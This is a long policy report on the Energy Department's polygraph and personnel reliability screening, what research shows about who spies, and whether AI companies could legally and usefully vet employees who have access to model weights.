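To deal with false positives, McSlarrow wanted a policy against denying anyone access solely because of a polygraph result. The existing rule barred only adverse personnel actions, such as dismissal, on that basis, which he found odd because the department used the test to decide about access. He compared a failed test to an anonymous tip, which investigators check rather than treat as proof because the tipster may be mistaken or malicious. If the department investigated "full bore" and found nothing, the test result would not be enough to deny the employee access. McSlarrow was fairly confident that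 such an investigation would expose a real spy.

He relied on his argument for "defense in depth" to address false negatives. He wanted officials to think of a passed polygraph like a clean background check, which shows only that investigators found no evidence of disloyalty.

Comparing a polygraph result to a tip is useful, but it makes the polygraph seem more informative than it is. A tip usually contains something to check, such as a name, a meeting or a payment. A significant response shows only that a person reacted to a question, for example about foreign contacts. Fienberg doubted that the department would start a full investigation of an employee because of one anonymous tip.

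### The replies

Bingaman thought the plan was an improvement but said it "certainly is not where the logic would lead us". He said the committee had found that screening was unreliable, and the department had concluded that it should do less screening. He estimated that the department would still test about 5,000 people every five years, and that about 800 of them would fail despite being innocent. McSlarrow replied that the department's actual rate of positive results was far lower than Bingaman's estimate implied, but he would discuss the numbers only in a closed session. He argued that if a false positive never led to a decision against an employee, the department would have "taken care of the false positive problem". Bingaman said this would not solve the morale problem.

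Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives, but it doesn't make a failed test more informative. At the sensitive cutoff in the National Research Council's example, about 720 innocent employees would fail if 4,500 people were tested, compared with 3,200 if 20,000 were. The number of spies caught would fall in the same proportion, unless spies were more common among people with the most sensitive access. McSlarrow had a better reason for narrowing the program, which was that each spy caught in the smaller group would probably have done more damage.

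Fienberg said his committee had not reacted positively to the April proposal, but he was "very gratified" by the new one. He accepted that testing a small number of people with the most sensitive access might have a place, provided the department fully acknowledged the test's limits. But he agreed with Bingaman that they still differed with the department over screening. He preferred the management and technical changes that John Hamre's commission had recommended, which would make secrets harder to steal and thefts easier to detect.

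The Atomic Energy Commission had listed nine thefts of product material as admitted at Oak Ridge in 1946. He also told the senators that these had turned out to be a hoax and that nothing was missing. He had learned about the program from documents that the historian Ken Alder had shared with him.

Domenici, who chaired the hearing and had received McSlarrow's testimony only the night before, was the most pleased. He called the plan "a giant step in the right direction". Representative Ellen Tauscher was relieved by the partial reversal but still objected to making scientists' careers depend on "voodoo science". She wrote that it made little difference to the scientists whether the department tested 20,000 people or 6,000, because one false positive could ruin a career.

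### The 2006 rule

McSlarrow expected a new proposal by the end of 2003, but it appeared only in January 2005. The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) largely followed his plan, with mandatory tests before access and every five years for the smaller group, and random tests for the larger one. Public interest had faded by then. The department received ten sets of written comments, compared with 105 in 1999, and nobody spoke at the public hearing. Only one commenter supported the department's reliance on the polygraph.

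The final version, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), took effect on October 30, 2006, and went further than McSlarrow had. People in the most sensitive positions now undergo a counterintelligence evaluation before they get access and every five years afterwards. It starts with a review of their security file and other information the department already has. According to the department's explanation of the rule, a polygraph test follows only in five situations:

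- The evaluation turns up a "foreign nexus", meaning specific signs of secret dealings with foreign powers or terrorists, contact with foreign intelligence services, or other hostile activity on their behalf.
- The employee will work within the department on another agency's activities, and that agency requires a test.
- The employee is moving to another agency that asks for a test.
- The department selects the employee for a random evaluation.
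- The department is investigating a specific incident with a possible foreign connection.

The department estimated that it would test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Officials described the change as an end to screening without specific cause, which is true of the old tests given every five years. But random tests, and tests that another agency requires as a condition of access, are still screening tests because neither depends on a specific cause.

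Everyone in a position that requires an evaluation can be selected for a random test, as can other security staff, people with access to certain weapons information and administrators of classified systems. Statisticians at the department's Energy Information Administration designed the selection method, which gives everyone eligible an equal chance of being picked each time. The department chose random tests because the National Academies committee had written that they probably deter people more than predictable ones do, although the committee had no direct evidence of deterrence.

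As a rough calculation, suppose such a program tests 2,000 people a year from a pool of 10,000, and the test catches 40 percent of spies. A spy in the pool then has a 20 percent chance of being tested in any year, and an 8 percent chance of failing a test. About a third of the pool will go five years without a test. On average, people take as many tests as they would on a five-year schedule, but a spy can't count on a safe period after each one. He normally gets at least ten working days' notice, which leaves him time to ask his handlers for advice.

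### Failing a test and refusing one

The department cannot take away someone's access because of a polygraph result alone. Section 709.25 of the rule prohibits both an adverse personnel action and "an adverse access recommendation" made solely because of a significant response or an inconclusive test. The Congressional Research Service reports this correctly in one place, but in another it says that access "can be denied" based on the results.

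The section mentions only the recommendation made by the head of the counterintelligence office, but a program manager makes the decision. The department fills this gap in its explanation of the rule, where it promises not to base any adverse decision on access solely on a test result. It can still consider a poor result alongside other information, and the rule does not specify how serious that information must be. The protection also does not cover admissions, so the department can act on what an employee tells the examiner.

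If the evidence is unclear, the head of counterintelligence may convene an advisory review board that includes the employee's program managers and, for contractor employees, laboratory management. McSlarrow had worried that officials would leave difficult cases undecided, but the rule sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

Examiners must now tell people that they will make video and audio recordings of the session. One commenter had asked for this to protect both sides. The department refused to give employees copies automatically, though they can request them under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act. It also rejected a proposal for independent oversight of its examiners.

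The rule is harsher on people who refuse a test than the 1999 rule was. The department must now deny them access to the protected information, and it may also review their security clearance. An employee who takes the test and fails can't lose access for that reason alone.

### The policy since 2006

On October 31, 2006, one day after the rule took effect, the department certified that it was fully implemented, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The certification ended the old testing requirements a month later. Los Alamos learned only in the spring of 2007 that random testing was starting, when it received a list of employees to test, according to a laboratory memo on the blog *LANL: The Rest of the Story*.

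The rule has hardly changed since 2006. As of August 2026, the sections of the Code of Federal Regulations on who can face a test match the 2006 text. Section 709.25, *Limits on use of polygraph examination results* (2006), also matches it in a copy from February 2026.

Congress changed the law behind it slightly in 2018, adding a clause that allows the department to include dual nationals who need classified access in the program during a counterintelligence investigation. The department has not added this to the sections on who can be tested, but it can already test anyone with classified access after a specific incident with a possible foreign connection. Congress moved the law to another part of the U.S. Code in December 2025. The current version, *Department of Energy counterintelligence polygraph program* (2025), still requires the department to take the National Academies review into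 account.

The department does not seem to have published a count of its tests since the estimate for 2006–2007, or any results from the new program, so outsiders cannot tell how many people fail, how many of them lose access, or whether random tests have exposed anyone.

In its written policy, the department adopted much of the committee's advice. It tests far fewer people, treats a failed test as a reason to investigate, and specifically provides for tests about particular incidents, which have the best scientific support. But it still uses the polygraph for screening. McSlarrow justified this by reading the committee's main conclusion as an objection only to decisions based on the polygraph alone. Fienberg's testimony does not support that reading, since he agreed that the department was continuing a kind of testing the evidence did not justify.

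The department had also kept the polygraph in its accelerated clearance program. After the National Academies report, it reviewed the practice, decided that there were enough other safeguards, and left it out of the new rule.

The committee's call for better research has had less effect. Congress provided $500,000 for the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to study new ways to assess people for security purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, they concluded in a 2006 report that researchers needed more data on real security breaches. Congress had also asked which agencies should support further research, but the two offices did not name any.

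The Energy Department could supply some of that data, but its own rule requires it to destroy all the polygraph records except the examiner's report 90 days after an evaluation ends favorably. If an employee who passed later turns out to be a spy, nobody will be able to check the charts for what the examiner missed.

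## Lifestyle screening and the predictors of espionage

The Energy Department no longer gives guards and drivers a polygraph test just because they handle nuclear material. It still checks them every year for heavy drinking, drug use, mental illness and money trouble. Lifestyle screening means judging a person's trustworthiness from matters like these, along with associations and conduct. Other people can verify a debt or a drug test, which gives lifestyle screening one clear advantage over a polygraph chart, but it is harder to establish whether debt is a good predictor of spying.

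### The Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy's main program of this kind is the Human Reliability Program, which it created in January 2004 by merging two older programs. According to the National Research Council, one was meant to keep people with emotional, mental or physical incapacities away from nuclear explosives. The other was the Personnel Security Assurance Program, and Congress had ordered in 1999 that its members take polygraphs. The department expected a single set of requirements to be stronger and more efficient.

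The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, covers people who:

- have access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, or guard or transport them
- work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives or certain components
- know the weak points in the protection of such shipments
- could do comparable damage in some other job, if a senior official agrees to include it

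Before nominating a job for the program, managers must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary and, if so, use those controls where practicable. The rule therefore gives priority to limiting what employees can do over assessing the employees themselves, much as Sandia's senior scientists had recommended in 1999.

Everyone in the program needs a Q clearance, the department's highest, and goes through four checks a year:

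| Check | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | The supervisor | Reporting any of 13 kinds of concern, including arrests, deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, depression and trouble coping with stress |
| Medical assessment | A physician and a clinical psychologist | A medical examination and a psychological interview, with a psychological test at the start and every third year |
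| Management evaluation | A program official | Weighing the first two checks and the results of random drug and alcohol tests |
| Security review | A personnel security specialist | Going through the person's security file |

Employees take the random tests at least once every 12 months, and anyone who does not appear within two hours is treated as having refused. People with nuclear explosive duties can't drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work. Anyone whose breath test shows an alcohol level of 0.02 percent or higher must go home and stay off program duties for 24 hours. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen must wait five years to qualify. After five consecutive days of sick leave, employees must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties. They must also report any condition that needs medication or treatment, and any worrying behavior by colleagues in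 the program. For some jobs, the department adds a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take that person off the work immediately. Under the rule, this removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay. Program officials then investigate. They can reinstate the person, require treatment or another step first, or recommend revoking the certification to the senior federal manager at the site, who makes the decision. The employee has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge.

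At the hearing the employee can bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, but has to show that the decision was "clearly erroneous" or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge can't consider evidence that the employee has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any doubt against the employee. Either side can then appeal to an under secretary. These terms are much harsher than those for a failed polygraph, which the department can't use as its only reason for denying access.

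### Fitness and loyalty

Harsh screening terms are easier to defend when the screening is for fitness to do dangerous work. A technician who arrives drunk to work on a warhead is a danger whether or not he is loyal. A breath test measures alcohol directly, and the harm it is meant to prevent could happen the same day. Drinking problems are also common enough that a program can find real cases and learn from them.

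These checks do little to detect disloyalty. A spy who is sober, healthy and careful with money would pass all of them. The rule defines reliability as the ability to follow both security and safety rules, but it keeps certification separate from the security clearance. Officials can refuse to certify someone even after the department has resolved a security concern in that person's favor and left the clearance in place.

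### Clearances and continuous vetting

Most people with access to secrets never enter the Human Reliability Program, but all of them need a security clearance. Since 2017, federal officials have used 13 guidelines, set out in a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, to decide who gets one. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of computer systems. Officials weigh how serious and how recent a problem is and whether it is likely to recur. An old debt that someone is paying off, for example, need not prevent a clearance.

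The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders only every five or ten years. In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defense contractor, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had passed repeated background investigations, and had told medical and security staff about his mental health complaints in the month before the attack.

Under continuous vetting, which has largely replaced these reinvestigations, computers check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. Investigators follow up when the checks turn up an event such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. The system should find such events much sooner than reinvestigations would, but only if somebody has recorded them.

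### What researchers know about American spies

The fullest study of American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been betraying secrets for about 20 years. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992), the first report from the center's database, covers 117 people. The fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 who spied or tried to in that period. Most had been convicted, but the database includes some who defected, died or made a plea bargain on a lesser charge. Researchers coded each case mainly from court records, news stories and books.

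| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Were 40 or older when they began | 16 | 18 | 34 | 68 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Main motive: grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Main motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

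Two-thirds of these people already held a clearance when they began spying, so the government had investigated them and found them trustworthy. Some of those findings may have been correct at the time, because the person turned to spying only later. Other investigations cleared people who had already been recruited. Kendall Myers, for example, got Secret and then Top Secret clearances at the State Department after Cuban intelligence recruited him and told him to find a job with access to secrets.

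Another 62 people held no clearance. Of these, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. Ten passed on classified information they remembered from earlier jobs, so vetting current clearance holders would not have covered them.

Money was the main motive for about half of the 209 and played some part for 136. Grievances, usually about treatment at work, played some part for 59. Herbig also recorded personal troubles in the six months before the spying began. Sixty-eight people, or 33 percent, had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. These categories overlap. The true figures could be higher, because news stories leave things out, or lower, because reporters look hard for debts and affairs once they know that someone was a spy.

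According to a model that Herbig cites, a person under strain thinks about spying for months until one more setback, such as another bill from a divorce lawyer, prompts them to act. A 2006 study from Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with employees who had sabotaged their employers' computers, and found that stressful events had contributed in most cases. Worrying behavior was often visible beforehand, and many employers had missed or ignored broken rules.

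Foreign ties seem to have become more important. Divided loyalties, including commitment to a foreign country or a cause such as communism, were the main motive for 24 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989. Part of the increase comes from a broader definition of espionage, since the recent cases include more people who broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents. But Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, cited the database's 2008 report as showing that 65 percent of American spies were still native born.

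### Why common traits predict so little

The database contains only spies, so it can show how many spies were in debt but not whether debt is more common among spies than among their loyal colleagues. The Carnegie Mellon study has the same limitation because it compared one group of wrongdoers with another.

Sex is one trait on which spies can be roughly compared with everyone who had access to secrets. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 61 (91 percent) were men. But Herbig reports that about four times as many men as women held government and military jobs with access to secrets. If 80 percent of the people with access were men, a man with access was only 91/80, or about 1.1, times as likely to be a spy as the average person with access.

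Nobody has published the same comparison for debt, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that 30 percent of spies have serious trouble with debt, which is close to Herbig's figure, and that 10 percent of loyal employees do, which is invented. Debt then multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by 3. At a laboratory with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, the results would be:

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
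|---|---|---|---|
| Serious debt trouble | 3 | 999 | 1,002 |
| No such trouble | 7 | 8,991 | 8,998 |

Only 1 in 334 employees in debt would be a spy, and most spies would not be in debt. By comparison, failing a polygraph at the sensitive cutoff in the National Academies review multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by 5. If 30 percent of loyal employees were in debt, the same share as among spies, debt would not help distinguish the two groups.

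Combining traits helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a recent divorce and a grievance at work were each as informative as debt, and that the three were unrelated. Someone with all three would have about a 1 in 38 chance of being a spy. But fewer than 3 percent of spies would have all three, so the laboratory would probably identify about ten loyal employees and no spy. In reality the traits are related, since divorce often causes debt, so having all three is weaker evidence of spying than this calculation implies.

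Conduct closer to the crime should be much more informative. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, began an affair in 2011 with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student, gave her classified information and asked his wife for a divorce. Many loyal people have affairs and get divorced, but very few disguise a lover's identity on their disclosure forms, as Bishop did by changing the student's name to a man's. Unexplained wealth is another such sign, though it usually appears only after the spying has begun. Herbig found reports of it in 44 of the 209 cases.

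### Attempts to measure the results

In 1941, in an early attempt at loyalty screening, Congress gave the FBI $100,000 to look for federal employees who belonged to subversive organizations. Several thousand complaints led to 36 dismissals, according to Wulf, and a committee that reviewed the search for the Attorney General called the results "utterly disproportionate to the resources expended". Wulf thinks the number was low partly because officials did not count most Communist-front organizations as subversive. The number of dismissals can't show how many of the 36 people were dangerous or how many dangerous people kept their jobs.

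There is better evidence on ordinary misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, combined 104 studies of questionnaires that employers use to judge honesty. Scores correlated at 0.32 with theft, rule-breaking and other bad behavior at work, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own behavior, but only 0.15 when the information came from employers' records. These tests can modestly improve a hiring decision, but they were not designed to find spies, who are far rarer than dishonest employees and have more reason to give false answers.

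The Department of Energy does not seem to have published any measure of how well the Human Reliability Program predicts accidents, theft or espionage, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide one. The department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), part of a deregulation drive, would have made many department rules expire after one year unless extended. It gave the Human Reliability Program five years because the program helps protect people, facilities, materials and information, but included no figures on the program's results. The department withdrew the plan on July 9, 2026, after critical comments, though an identical proposal remained open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the program's rules are reviewed before an expiry date, that would be a good time to publish its results.

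### The case for regular checks

Regular checks can be worthwhile even if they hardly ever identify a spy. One of the Human Reliability Program's stated aims is early diagnosis and treatment. An employee who completes an approved program for drug or alcohol problems can return to the work, with unannounced tests and relevant counseling for three years. If debt or a failing marriage pushes some people towards spying, help with these problems might prevent a few cases without the employer having to know who would have spied. Help also does little harm to the hundreds of loyal people who receive it, whereas treating them as suspects could harm them all.

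Another advantage of records over polygraph charts is that employees can dispute them. An employee can prove that a debt on their credit report belongs to someone else, but cannot prove that a strong reaction to a question about espionage was misread.

The database also gives a reason to check people repeatedly. Half of those who began spying after 1989 were 40 or older when they started, so an investigation at hiring might have found nothing. Of the 258 means of detection that Herbig could identify, 83 were surveillance and 71 were tips. These counts are rough because the authorities often conceal how they caught someone, but they suggest that what other people notice helps to catch spies.

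Many people are reluctant to report a colleague. In a 1994 poll, the public split evenly between those who would immediately report someone for breaking security rules and those who would first ask the person to stop. People in later focus groups said they would report conduct with a clear link to security, such as keeping classified documents at home, but saw less reason to report drinking or marital problems. That distinction is sensible, and asking employees to report nearly any oddity in a colleague may produce fewer useful reports.

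### The costs

An employee who knows that depression is on the supervisor's list may decide not to see a doctor. The Human Reliability Program would then make the workplace more dangerous, because an untreated illness is usually a greater risk than a treated one. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens at the weapons laboratories, but airline and private pilots face a similar problem. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots for *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss* (2022), and 56 percent said they had avoided health care in some way for fear of losing their medical certificate. The pilots who chose to answer may have been unusually worried about this. Still, the department can't assume that employees tell its doctors everything.

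Questions about foreign ties affect immigrants and their children most. The concern has some basis, because foreign intelligence services do approach people through relatives and shared loyalties. But many loyal scientists have family abroad, so foreign ties have the same weakness as debt as a predictor. Figures on spies' backgrounds can also mislead. People of Asian background made up 10 of the 67 spies who began after 1989, compared with 2 of the 68 who began before 1980, but the population and the government's priorities also changed over those years. If investigators look harder at Chinese American scientists, they will find more offenders among them, and those figures will seem to justify even closer scrutiny.

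The treatment of gay employees shows how an untested assumption can become policy. The Atomic Energy Commission's clearance criteria listed anyone who was "a homosexual or other sexual pervert" as a concern, unless there was adequate evidence of "rehabilitation". According to Wulf, who worked as a security officer for the commission, an official interviewed the applicant about his sexual history and current attitudes, and if doubts remained, sent him to a psychiatrist and then to a security board. Many applicants withdrew, and in Wulf's opinion, officials took this as an admission of guilt and a sign of weak character.

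The courts mostly upheld such decisions. In 1962 an electronics technician named Adams, who had a Secret clearance, applied for a Top Secret one. The Defense Department then suspended his Secret clearance because it found that he had had sex with men. In 1969 an appeals court ruled that the government did not have to show a "clear and present danger" that he would misuse his access.

The database offers little support for the policy's official justification, the risk of blackmail. Coercion of any kind was the main motive for 5 of the 209 offenders and a lesser motive for 6 others. The 5 for whom it was the main motive all began spying before 1980. Only 7 of the 173 offenders whose sexual orientation the researchers could establish were gay, though open sources are a poor guide to something that people had to hide. The policy also created much of the danger it was supposed to prevent, because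 a blackmailer could threaten a gay employee's career only while the government was willing to end it. In August 1995 President Clinton signed an order that prohibited officials from denying access to secrets because of sexual orientation alone.

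## Whether AI developers should use either tool

Companies that develop advanced AI already screen the people they hire, and some employ former intelligence officers to look for spies among their staff. Routine polygraph tests would break federal law in nearly every case. The companies' most valuable secrets include their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

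### Insiders at AI companies

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report.

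Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the allegations from the Justice Department's press release. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. In August and September 2026, he allegedly asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and where executives met outside partners. Cameras recorded him several times near the conference room, which he was not authorized to enter. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it filmed him looking behind the television. His lawyer said the allegations seemed wholly out of character.

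The press release did not accuse any government of involvement. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors later cited Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family when they argued for keeping him in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that he was eventually released on a $1 million bond, and that prosecutors asked a judge to revoke it in late November.

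A polygraph test when Alfozan was hired could have covered only his past, and nothing public suggests that he had done anything wrong by then. If the allegations are true, the questions he typed in August were a better warning. But honest employees often look up meeting rooms, so an alarm based on such questions would also produce many false positives. A lock on the door would have been simpler, and researchers in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026) similarly called for tighter controls on what employees can reach.

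Juries have decided two other cases of insiders at technology companies. In one, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 on four counts of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors said he had avoided detection by pasting material into a notes application, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. They later added charges of economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

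The older case concerns Twitter, which was not an AI company. Two employees gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022. A good investigator looking outside the office might have found that Ding had other employers and that Abouammo had taken money from a Saudi official.

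Some people try to get inside under a false name. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026 that applicants with false identities had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on people after they joined. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the filing and summarizes a Financial Times report on how the companies are responding:

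- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. It has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones.
- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it vets people strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risks.
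- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

None of the three seems to have published results, such as how many applicants it has turned away or how many thefts it has stopped. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's measures were in place when someone hid the recorder.

### Proposals for vetting and clearances

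No AI company or government agency appears to have publicly proposed polygraph tests for AI companies' staff. The government has instead considered nationality rules, help with vetting and, most recently, security clearances.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The help offered includes threat intelligence, joint exercises and personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

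About a week later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export license before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recounts the episode and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, until the industry objected.

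The nearest thing to a clearance requirement is one that the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering in December 2026 for sensitive AI work on cryptography, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. One of them said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it would become classified. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

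The NSA's idea covers one kind of research, not everyone who handles model weights. A wider requirement would be far more disruptive because, with limited exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance. It would also take time, since clearing thousands of company employees would add to the clearance system's workload. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing clearance procedures could not bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough for a national security crisis.

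### What the 1988 act allows

President Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on June 27, 1988. Before it passed, senators heard testimony that some 400,000 workers a year suffered at work after wrongly failing polygraph tests. Nobody could have counted such cases exactly, because that would have required knowing which workers had told the truth.

Under the act, most private employers may not require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie-detector test. They also may not use the results of one or punish anyone for refusing. The act makes exceptions for certain jobs at security firms and drug companies, but none for AI companies.

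The ban covers polygraphs, voice-stress analyzers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to judge a person's honesty. It would probably also cover a machine-learning lie detector like the one described in Stanciuc's *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (2026). Software that looks for lies in an employee's written messages may not count as a "device".

A private employer may use a polygraph, but no other lie detector, to investigate a specific loss such as a theft or an act of industrial espionage. The main conditions are:

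- The employee had access to the missing property.
- The employer has reasonable grounds to suspect that this employee was involved.
- The employer explains the loss and the grounds for suspicion in writing before the test.

The employee can stop the test at any time. The employer can't dismiss or discipline anyone because of the charts, or because of a refusal, without other supporting evidence.

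This exemption fits the scientific evidence fairly well, since the research on specific incidents is much stronger than the research on screening. Suppose one of 20 people with access to a model's weights stole them. If the test catches 80 percent of guilty people and fails 16 percent of innocent ones, a person who fails has about a 21 percent chance of being the thief. The company could not test all 20, because under Labor Department rules opportunity alone is not grounds for suspicion. It would need evidence against particular people, such as an unexplained download, and would probably have to get it from its computer logs.

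The act also does not apply to government employers, and it lets the federal government itself test some contractors' staff for intelligence or counterintelligence purposes. This includes staff of the Energy Department's contractors in nuclear defense work, so the department could test laboratory employees who did not work directly for the government. It also includes staff of contractors for the Defense Department, the NSA, the CIA and the FBI, and other contractors' staff with access to Top Secret information.

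The FBI exemption covers only people working on the contract, while the Defense Department exemption refers to any employee of any contractor. Read literally, the Defense Department clause would let the government give counterintelligence polygraphs to the staff of an AI company that sells to the Pentagon, whatever they work on. There is no public sign that the government has tried this, and a court might read the clause more narrowly.

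### California law

The federal act leaves stricter state laws in force, and most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California. The state's Labor Code forbids private employers to demand a polygraph or similar test as a condition of employment. An employer that asks for a voluntary test must first tell the person in writing that it cannot require one. After a theft, a California company could ask a suspect to take a polygraph but could not require it. Another state law requires a person's written consent before anyone analyzes their voice to judge whether they are telling the truth.

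Lifestyle screening is legal in principle, but several laws limit what employers can ask. Under the federal Americans with Disabilities Act, employers can't ask applicants about disabilities, including mental illness, before offering them a job. They can ask current employees about disabilities only if the questions are related to the job and the business needs the answers. California has similar rules. A company would have trouble showing that it needs to give all its engineers a yearly psychological interview like the one in the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program.

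California also protects employees' political activity and, in most jobs, their use of cannabis away from work. The cannabis law makes an exception for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. Employers generally can't use credit reports except for certain jobs, such as those with access to trade secrets, which presumably include jobs working on model weights. So a company could check for debt, but would have to leave out much of what a government lifestyle examination covers.

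When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this right to a copy can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the information and give the company only a recommendation.

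That would solve the company's problem, but applicants couldn't correct mistakes in a report they aren't allowed to see. If the government takes on this work, it should at least give rejected applicants a reviewer who can see the evidence.

### Two spies among 2,000 employees

Suppose an AI company gives 2,000 people access to its model weights, and two of them are spies. That is 1 in 1,000, the same base rate as in the National Research Council's example. With the council's two cutoffs and an accuracy index of 0.90, the average results would be:

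| | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that both spies pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive cutoff | 1.6 | about 320 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Lenient cutoff | 0.4 | about 8 | 5% | 64% |

The last column assumes that the two spies' results are independent. Two spies coached by the same intelligence service would be more likely to pass together.

With the sensitive cutoff, the company would have to investigate about 320 people. If each case took one investigator a month, 27 investigators would need a year to finish. In the meantime, the company could either suspend these people, who make up almost a sixth of those who work with its models, or let them keep their access. If one in ten of the innocent people who failed resigned in anger, 32 people who know the company's methods would leave, many of them for competitors.

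With the lenient cutoff, the company could watch all of the eight or so people who failed, but most likely neither spy would be among them.

An AI company might have more spies than a weapons laboratory, because intelligence services are targeting it and the government has not investigated its staff. If 10 of the 2,000 people tested were spies, about 8 of them and 318 innocent people would fail at the sensitive cutoff, so 1 in 41 of those who failed would be a spy. At the lenient cutoff, 2 of the 10 people who failed would be spies, a much better ratio than before, but the other 8 spies would pass and still have access to the weights.

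A check for debt would do no better. At the partly invented rates used earlier, it would flag about 200 loyal people and have only an even chance of flagging either of two spies.

### How AI companies differ from weapons laboratories

Some screening is more useful at an AI company than it was at Los Alamos because AI companies lack a clearance system. The Energy Department already had background checks, periodic reinvestigations and financial monitoring when it added the polygraph in 1999. An AI company may start with little more than a résumé and some interviews, so its first proper check can reveal a lot. This is a stronger argument for confirming people's identities and past jobs than for using the polygraph, because a false name is a plain lie that records can expose.

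But the clearance system also gives employees some protection. The Energy Department's rule, for example, limits what the department can do to someone who fails a polygraph, whereas a private company in California can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason. If Congress changed the 1988 act to let AI companies use polygraphs, it would have to add similar protections.

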